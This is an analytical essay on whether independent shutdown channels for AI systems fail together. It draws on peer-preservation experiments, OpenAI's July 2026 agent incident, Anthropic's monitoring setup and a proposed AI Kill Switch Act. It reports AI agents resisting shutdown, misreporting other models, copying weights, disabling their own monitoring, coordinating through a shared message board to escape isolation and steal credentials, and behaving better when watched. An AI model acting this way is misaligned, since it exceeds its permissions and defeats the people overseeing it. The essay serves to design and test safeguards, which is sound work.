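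The rate also rose with the number of agents, but it could have risen even if the agents did not influence each other. If each agent independently interferes 10 percent of the time, and a run counts when any of them does, two agents would produce interference in 19 percent of runs and five agents in 41 percent. Showing that the agents influenced each other would require more interference than this calculation predicts.

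The Bulgarian news article *ИИ иска право на самозащита* reports that some models in the experiment discussed how to interfere without setting off warnings. According to the article, the researchers do not take the results as a sign of consciousness, and they call for safeguards that AI systems cannot bypass.

Agents do not always side with each other. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions* reports that three agents sabotaged each other when Anthropic gave them conflicting instructions for the same programming task. How one agent treats another thus seems to depend heavily on what each has been told to do. Relying on rivalry as a safeguard would be unwise, though, because an agent that attacks its rivals may also attack the shutdown system.

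Some evidence comes from outside such experiments. Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI-Agent schaltet eigene Überwachung ab* says OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its newer agents had weakened their own safety monitoring during internal programming work, and that it had no satisfactory explanation yet. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how agents also coordinated with each other during the July attack on Hugging Face. These cases show that interference with safeguards and cooperation between agents both occur in real work, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody has published how many similar agents behaved well.

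### When one AI system has to stop another

Many companies are starting to use one AI agent to supervise others, so an AI model may well monitor or operate a shutdown channel. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers warned that such agents could be reluctant to recommend a shutdown or report a failure, according to Fortune (2026).

A silent monitor can disable even a strong channel. Take the guard at the circuit breaker, for which d was 0.05, and suppose that he acts only on an alarm from an AI monitor. If the monitor protects the other system 38 percent of the time (a figure borrowed from the Stuttgart and Oxford experiment purely as an illustration), the breaker fails to stop a resisting system with a probability of

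0.38 + 0.62 × 0.05 ≈ 0.41

which is eight times as high as before. Any other channel that waited for the same alarm would fail on the same occasions.

Separate AI monitors for each channel would be better, but their failures might still share a cause. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz team suggests "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" as one explanation. If training produced such an aversion in one model, every copy of that model would have it. A system might then resist shutdown for the same reason that its monitor fails to report it, even if nobody had compromised the monitor.

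An average rate across many models can hide how strong this dependence is. Suppose three AI operators each control one channel, and the average operator fails to stop its partner in 38.3 percent of cases. Multiplying the three rates gives a joint failure probability of 5.6 percent. But suppose half of all available models fail 70 percent of the time and the other half only 6.6 percent, which gives the same average. A company that picks one model at random and uses it for all three channels then faces a joint failure probability of

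(0.70³ + 0.066³) / 2 ≈ 0.17

or three times the simple product, even if the three copies act independently once the company has chosen the model. If they all act alike, the probability is 38.3 percent.

Using a different model for each channel would bring the average back to 5.6 percent in this example if the models' tendencies were unrelated, but they may not be. Peer preservation appeared in models from American and Chinese companies, both open-weight and closed, so buying from several suppliers is weak evidence of independence.

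The experiments suggest ways to reduce the coupling. Agents protected trusted partners more than hostile ones, and familiar agents more than strangers. An AI monitor should therefore probably have no history of working with the systems it watches and no access to their messages. It could report what it observes, such as an unusual file transfer, and let people decide whether to shut the system down. A monitor that does not know the consequences of its report has less reason to distort it, though a capable monitor might guess them.

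A fixed rule that cuts a connection when traffic exceeds a limit will miss many kinds of danger, as the fixed rules did in the earlier test of AI safeguards. But it takes no account of what the other system is, so it will not leave the connection open to protect that system.

### One shutdown at a time

None of these experiments measures joint failure across separate channels. In Palisade's test and Google DeepMind's version of it, each model faced one shutdown mechanism, and the run ended when the model complied or got past it. The results therefore show how often a model defeats one channel in one setting, but they can't be used to estimate P(B given A), the probability that a second channel fails given that the first has failed.

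The results for Gemini 3 Pro come closest. It misreported another model's performance, interfered with the shutdown and copied the weights, so a single model can act against quite different safeguards. But the researchers used different scenarios for these behaviours. A model that interferes with one safeguard in 50 percent of runs in one scenario, and with a second safeguard in 50 percent of runs in another, might defeat both in half of all real demands or in none.

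Testing directly whether weak channels fail independently would not be difficult. Researchers could give a model two separate shutdown mechanisms in the same run and count how often it defeats both. If it defeats each in 20 percent of runs, it should defeat both in 4 percent if the failures are independent and in 20 percent if they are completely dependent. In 300 runs, that would be about 12 joint failures or 60. Because the failures are so frequent, this test would not need the three million demands required to confirm a joint failure rate of one in a million.

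Testing for independence would take more runs if the shutdown channels rarely failed. If a model defeats a simulated breaker in only 1 percent of runs and a software stop in 20 percent, independent failures would coincide in about one run out of 500. The researchers might need 5,000 runs to distinguish the 10 or so joint failures expected under independence from the 50 that would occur if the software stop failed every time the breaker did.

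They would also have to record failed attempts, which Palisade's measure leaves out. If a model resists in one run out of five and then always defeats both channels, q is 0.2, d is 1, and the channels fail together in 20 percent of runs. A model that always resists but defeats both channels only one time in five would produce the same rate. Better training might solve the problem in the first case, but in the second the operators would do better to look for the weakness that the two channels share.

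Even a well-designed test could give a rate that is too high or too low if the model recognises it as a test. Google DeepMind found that Gemini mentioned in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge in 33 percent of non-compliant runs without an instruction about shutdown, and in 89 percent of those with the simple instruction. A model that thinks the shutdown is part of a puzzle may resist in a test but comply in real use. Some models in the peer preservation study assessed another model honestly when they thought people were watching, so they may behave worse in real use than in a test. Repeating either test thousands of times would make the rate more precise but would not correct this error.

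## How separate are the shutdown channels being built and required?

Researchers can check without experimenting on a model whether two shutdown channels respond to the same alarm or accept the same password. In 2026, companies and governments described several ways of stopping an AI system in enough detail to compare them stage by stage. The methods for carrying out a stop are fairly varied, but the earlier stages mostly depend on the same monitors and the same few people.

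### From the alarm to the stop

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest published account of such a channel. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

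OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so the pause may come an hour after detection. Some of the events in July happened faster than that. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents obtained credentials from Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and shared them with other agents within 26 minutes. Pausing the first agent half an hour later would not have taken the credentials back.

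The rule rightly requires a team that is unsure to pause. But nothing stops automatically if nobody answers the page. When it published the technical report, OpenAI was still developing a way to end evaluations when staff do not respond, and tools to find and halt evaluations across the company. Its Control Room service already stops model output if the service itself fails.

The monitoring also doesn't cover everything. OpenAI requires it for training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, a stronger model. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which gives a company a reason not to monitor work that seems harmless.

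Staff can also stop an agent by revoking its credentials through the identity system, the software that checks who may do what. Before the incident, many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for an internal service. Revoking it would have cut off all of those jobs, so staff had a reason to hesitate. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs in early July. DigiCert's Brian Trzupek recommends giving each agent its own identity, which avoids this problem, but the identity system itself is still shared. If staff also sign in through it to end a job or change a firewall, an agent that controls it could interfere with all three channels.

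Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on network isolation on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice. The NCSC recommends denying agents network access by default and allowing only the connections they need. DIGIT describes the NCSC's four-level scale for network access, which runs from unrestricted access to a locally hosted model with no external access. A similar scale for computing runs from agents that share a machine with other work to agents on dedicated hardware.

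Isolation of this kind does not need an alarm, because it limits an agent before anyone has noticed a problem. Operators do need an alarm to know when to cut the remaining connections in an emergency. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the NCSC also advises organisations to keep a way to "pull the plug" on an agent. If operators cut the network before sending the stop command, and both the command and the monitor's reports travel over that network, the command will not arrive and nobody will see whether the agent has stopped. A separate connection for control and monitoring would prevent this.

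A circuit breaker works without the network or the identity system. But in a rented data centre it belongs to another company, whose staff have to believe the person who calls and know which equipment to switch off. Some researchers have proposed chips that run only while they hold a valid licence, which an authority has to keep renewing. When the licence expires, the chip stops without any command. But if licences last 30 days, the chip will run for another 15 days on average after the authority decides to stop it. If the AI company issues its own licences, the keys for signing them may also be stored with its other credentials.

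The table compares the five channels. The first row follows OpenAI's description, and the others show how a company would probably arrange them.

| Channel | What detects the need | Who decides | What carries out the stop | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after an alert | AI monitors | Safety, security and research teams | Job-control software | Job records |
| Revoking credentials | The same monitors, or account alerts | The same teams | Identity system | Access records |
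| Cutting the network | The same monitors, or network sensors | The same teams | Firewalls and gateways | Traffic records |
| Cutting site power | A call from those teams | Site staff or the cloud company | Circuit breaker | Electricity meter |
| Refusing a chip licence | A report from the company or an inspector | Licensing authority | The chip | Absence of activity on the chip |

There are five channels here for carrying out a stop, but perhaps only two ways of detecting that one is needed. If all five channels depend on the AI monitors, and the monitors miss one dangerous episode in ten, all five will fail together in at least one in ten demands. Adding a second, independent detector would reduce that to about one in 50, even if it missed one episode in five.

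OpenAI has a second kind of detector, a cybersecurity tool that watches for unusual network and account activity. It raised the alarms in June and July. The tool usefully complements monitors that read a model's reasoning, because that reasoning can mislead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some of it by Anthropic, in which written reasoning did not always reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

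### One model behind several monitors

Anthropic's monitoring tools shared a more obvious component, the model they ran on. According to Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, the two main monitors that reviewed its staff's use of AI agents after the fact both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, as did a third tool that checked proposed changes to the company's code. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to evade the monitors, and the best strategy evaded two successive versions of one of them almost every time. The newer version withstood about seven or eight in ten of the tester's other strategies, compared with five in ten for the older version.

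By August, one of the two monitors had moved to Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's next report by the security blog ai.rud.is. The two monitors are only weakly diverse, because the same developer trained both models, probably with much of the same data and many of the same methods.

An alarm also has to reach a person. In April, a second stage discarded 95 percent of what one monitor flagged and passed about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. Anthropic tested this stage by adding five transcripts of simulated attacks to a day's traffic, and four reached the researcher. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for other dangers. A company could add more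 monitors and still lose their alarms if they all fed into this second stage.

The monitor that reads both requests and answers examined only 0.2 percent of exchanges in one category of internal traffic. If it samples exchanges at random, it has an 82 percent chance of missing every exchange in an attack that takes 100.

Anthropic also knows of simple ways to disable its monitoring, and leaves them out of the public version of its assessment so that future models will not learn them from training data. It thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find and exploit them unaided, but acknowledges that its defences rely significantly on secrecy. Relying on secrecy may be reasonable for one model over a few months, but a leak would be a common cause of failure, because every copy that had learned the weaknesses could exploit them in every monitor that shared them.

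Two incidents in the August report resemble Salem, where nobody noticed that the breakers had already failed once. From May 2025 to April 2026, a single setting turned off both the filters meant to block dangerous biological content for Anthropic's roughly 50,000 outside contractors and the record of what those filters would have flagged, so the record could not reveal the gap. Anthropic later had a model search the affected conversations, about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that staff read 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from deliberate tests and found no clearly concerning misuse.

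The second incident began when an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to launch further agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also outside the monitoring, so both safeguards failed on the same agents. One of these agents deleted many jobs, and staff learned of the agents only from the damage.

Even with good records, detection can take months. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and in July announced three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. A rule that gives staff 30 minutes to respond cannot help until someone detects the incident, which in this case took seven months.

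Anthropic has since widened its monitoring. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused higher-risk training for several weeks and built a detector for that training, similar to one it uses in cybersecurity evaluations. Reusing the design saves time, but both detectors may then miss the same behaviour.

Anthropic has also run small tests for collusion between monitors and the models they watch, and found no sign of it in Mythos Preview. However, Opus 4.6, another Claude model, did most of the grading, and Anthropic describes the scenarios as probably not very realistic. Researchers also spent tens of hours checking other transcripts by hand, including some they chose without using a model's scores. Those checks are better evidence because they do not rely on one Claude model to judge another.

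### Stopping the agents in June and July 2026

In July, supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI bypassed several safeguards through a service that their test environments shared. The company's technical report gives dates and often exact times for what followed, so readers can see which stages of shutdown worked.

The first opportunity to stop the agents came on 27 June, when the cybersecurity tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Nothing suggests that staff were unable to end it. The failure was in the decision, not in detection or shutdown, so more ways of stopping the agents would not have helped. OpenAI's new rule might have helped if it had covered this alert, because the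 staff could not have called the alarm false.

The agents used the service so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by 8 July. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found others, much as the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts.

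The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI learned of its own role only after another alarm, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about unusual account activity. At 14:43, the agents read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, so that tool and some of the systems it watched depended on the same store. Staff stopped the evaluation's active runs after investigating, but agents were still trying to extend their access four and a half hours after the alarm. If staff had received a page at 12:03 and followed the new rule, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

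On 20 July, OpenAI used several shutdown channels together. It blocked the evaluation from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July, staff reported that all work involving the family of research models had stopped. On 29 July, they found and shut down another version from that family, which had been running with little traffic.

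Those six days show why a shutdown channel should include confirmation. They also suggest that the inventory of what is running is an easily overlooked coupling factor. If the people who end jobs, revoke credentials and switch off machines all work from one list, every channel will miss a copy that isn't on it. Checking the list against electricity use or network traffic could reveal such a copy, because neither depends on anyone having registered the job.

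OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but agents had administrator access to the service again on 13 July and on 19 July. The agents on 19 July ran on a different model and used material that earlier agents had left behind. Using different models for different jobs therefore did not make the jobs independent, because one model's agents could pass their discoveries to another's.

OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation. It reasoned that agents would then have to defeat all of them at once. This holds when operators can restore each control as soon as it fails. But the agents had been leaving messages for each other since May, so a later agent could start where an earlier one had stopped. If nobody notices the first failure, a series of agents can defeat independent controls one at a time.

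OpenAI has begun to build more separation. High-risk jobs now have two layers of network isolation, one in the sandbox around each job and another in the wider computing cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to prevent a job from changing its own network boundary. These measures address connections that the incident exposed, so they should make a repeat much less likely. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is encouraging, but a new incident would be harder to catch than one OpenAI already knows about.

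OpenAI plans to have its own models test these boundaries continuously, and expects models to do most of its security work soon. Models can search for weaknesses faster than people can. But a model that shares its training with the models it is meant to contain may also share their blind spots, and experiments on peer preservation suggest that it might not always report what it finds. OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, access to study the agents' behaviour. Outside testers like these would be a useful check on the models' findings, particularly if they could choose their own tests.

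### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would legally require some of these capabilities. According to the U.S. House of Representatives, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. Its text is dated 13 July, so the drafters were not responding to that disclosure.

The bill covers companies that offer AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It applies to systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to do four things:

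- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The bill doesn't require a separate mechanism for each of these four functions. One control service could perform all of them, using one identity system and depending on one team to act. A company could therefore comply even if a single fault or successful attack would disable every function. As introduced, the bill does not mention independence between mechanisms.

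Ending users' access stops people from using the AI system, but it does not revoke the credentials that an agent uses to access other services. An agent that had already obtained a password elsewhere might still have it after its developer carried out the first three functions.

The department would have to consider a graduated approach, in which companies could slow a system down, disable one of its abilities or move essential work to a backup before shutting it down. It would also have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. Both provisions address the problem that operators may delay a shutdown if they fear its effects. The department would also publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, and could use them to recommend separate detectors or controls.

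A "covered incident" would give the department power to order a company to act. The term includes any of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

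Three of these four triggers require no physical or financial harm, which is a strength because waiting for a disaster would leave the shutdown channels less time to work. The department would still have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that an incident had occurred. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI's agents copied Hugging Face's source code about two days after first accessing its internal data, so orders based on such reports could come too late.

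The definition also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exception makes sense for experiments like Palisade's, which deliberately provoke interference. But OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they broke into another company's systems. A court might decide that the break-in was outside the test because the agents had left the test environment. The bill would be clearer if the exception did not apply when a system reached anyone who had not agreed to take part, or their computers.

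After a shutdown order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by audit, remote data, inspection or other forensic review. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill puts more emphasis on confirmation than most proposals do, and an outside check might have found the model version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July. But the check would come after a shutdown and show only whether the company had stopped the system that time. The bill does not require an earlier test of whether the shutdown mechanisms work or could fail together.

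Civil penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. However, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This rule encourages prompt repair but gives companies little reason to look for faults. If a stop mechanism breaks unnoticed and the company tests it once a year, it will have been broken for six months, on average, when staff find the fault. The company could then repair it within 30 days and owe no penalty. Read literally, the exemption might even cover a mechanism that failed during an emergency order.

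The department could require independence without specifying a technology. It could require at least one shutdown channel that did not use the company's main monitor, identity system or control software, and that a separate person had the authority to use. Companies would have to show what the channels shared, as nuclear operators do for diverse shutdown systems. Small details would matter, such as whether the separate person learned of an emergency only from whoever controlled the other channels.

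### What a joint test has to show

Inspecting designs can reveal a shared password or alarm, but only joint tests can measure how often all the channels fail on the same demand. If the true probability of joint failure is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that p is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, n must be large enough to make this probability no more than 5 percent when p is 0.001:

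0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

About 3,000 tests would therefore be enough if none ended in joint failure. If one did, the operators would need about 4,700 tests in all to support the same claim.

Each test has to cover the whole channel, from a sign of trouble to proof that the system has stopped. Sending 3,000 stop commands would test only the later stages, and OpenAI's main failure on 27 June came at an earlier stage. The tests also need to vary, because running one scenario 3,000 times on identical copies of a test environment would give a precise result for that scenario but little information about others.

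To measure dependence between two channels, testers have to present the same danger to both and record how each responds. Switching off one channel and checking that the other works is not enough. Suppose that a confusing alert causes both the monitor and the on-call staff to miss a danger. If testers disable the monitor by hand on an ordinary day, the staff may do well. But P(B given A) is the probability that the staff fail on occasions when the monitor would have failed without being disabled.

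People are the hardest part to test. A computer could run thousands of simulated shutdowns in a few days, but on-call staff who receive 30 false pages a day will soon stop treating them as emergencies. At one realistic drill a week, 3,000 drills would take about 58 years. A year of weekly drills without a failure would support only the claim that staff fail less than once in about 18 demands. If every channel waits for the same staff, drills alone can't support a much better figure for the whole arrangement. Engineers could far more often test an automatic stop for when nobody responds, like the one OpenAI is developing. It would help with unanswered pages, but not when staff respond and wrongly decide to continue.

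The AI system must also behave in the tests as it would in real use. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of the tests, behaves well in all of those, and never mistakes a real shutdown for a test. Then only the other 300 of the 3,000 tests are informative, and a perfect record supports a failure rate below 1 in 100 rather than below 1 in 1,000.

A system may behave differently in a different set-up even if it is not trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the evaluation could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its customer products. Thousands of clean tests on the customer version would therefore reveal little about the same model in a research environment, where the July incident began.

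The choice of tasks can hide a problem in the same way. The evaluation contained 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also generally more likely to take part. A shutdown test that used short, solvable tasks would miss the conditions in which these agents most often overstepped their bounds.

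Testers can run fewer tests if they measure separately how often the model resists shutdown and how often its resistance defeats every channel. If 299 realistic tests produce no resistance, the probability of resistance, q, is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If testers then have the model attack the channels on purpose and 29 attempts produce no joint failure, fewer than 10 percent of such attacks defeat every channel, with the same confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for joint failure caused by resistance, with at least 90 percent confidence overall, after 328 tests instead of about 3,000. Accidental failures would need a separate estimate. The method also assumes that a model attacking on request tries as hard and knows as much as one that resists for its own reasons. METR's tester found the most successful strategy against Anthropic's monitors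 after weeks of work, so 29 quick attempts could easily miss a strategy that defeats every channel.

A good result may not stay valid for long, because d can change with each new model and an update to the identity system can create a new connection between channels. If a company replaces its main model every three months and wants to repeat 3,000 tests each time, it has to run about 33 a day. That is practical for the automated stages but not for the human decision, where the company would have to rely mainly on clear rules, occasional surprise drills and giving more than one person the authority to stop the system.
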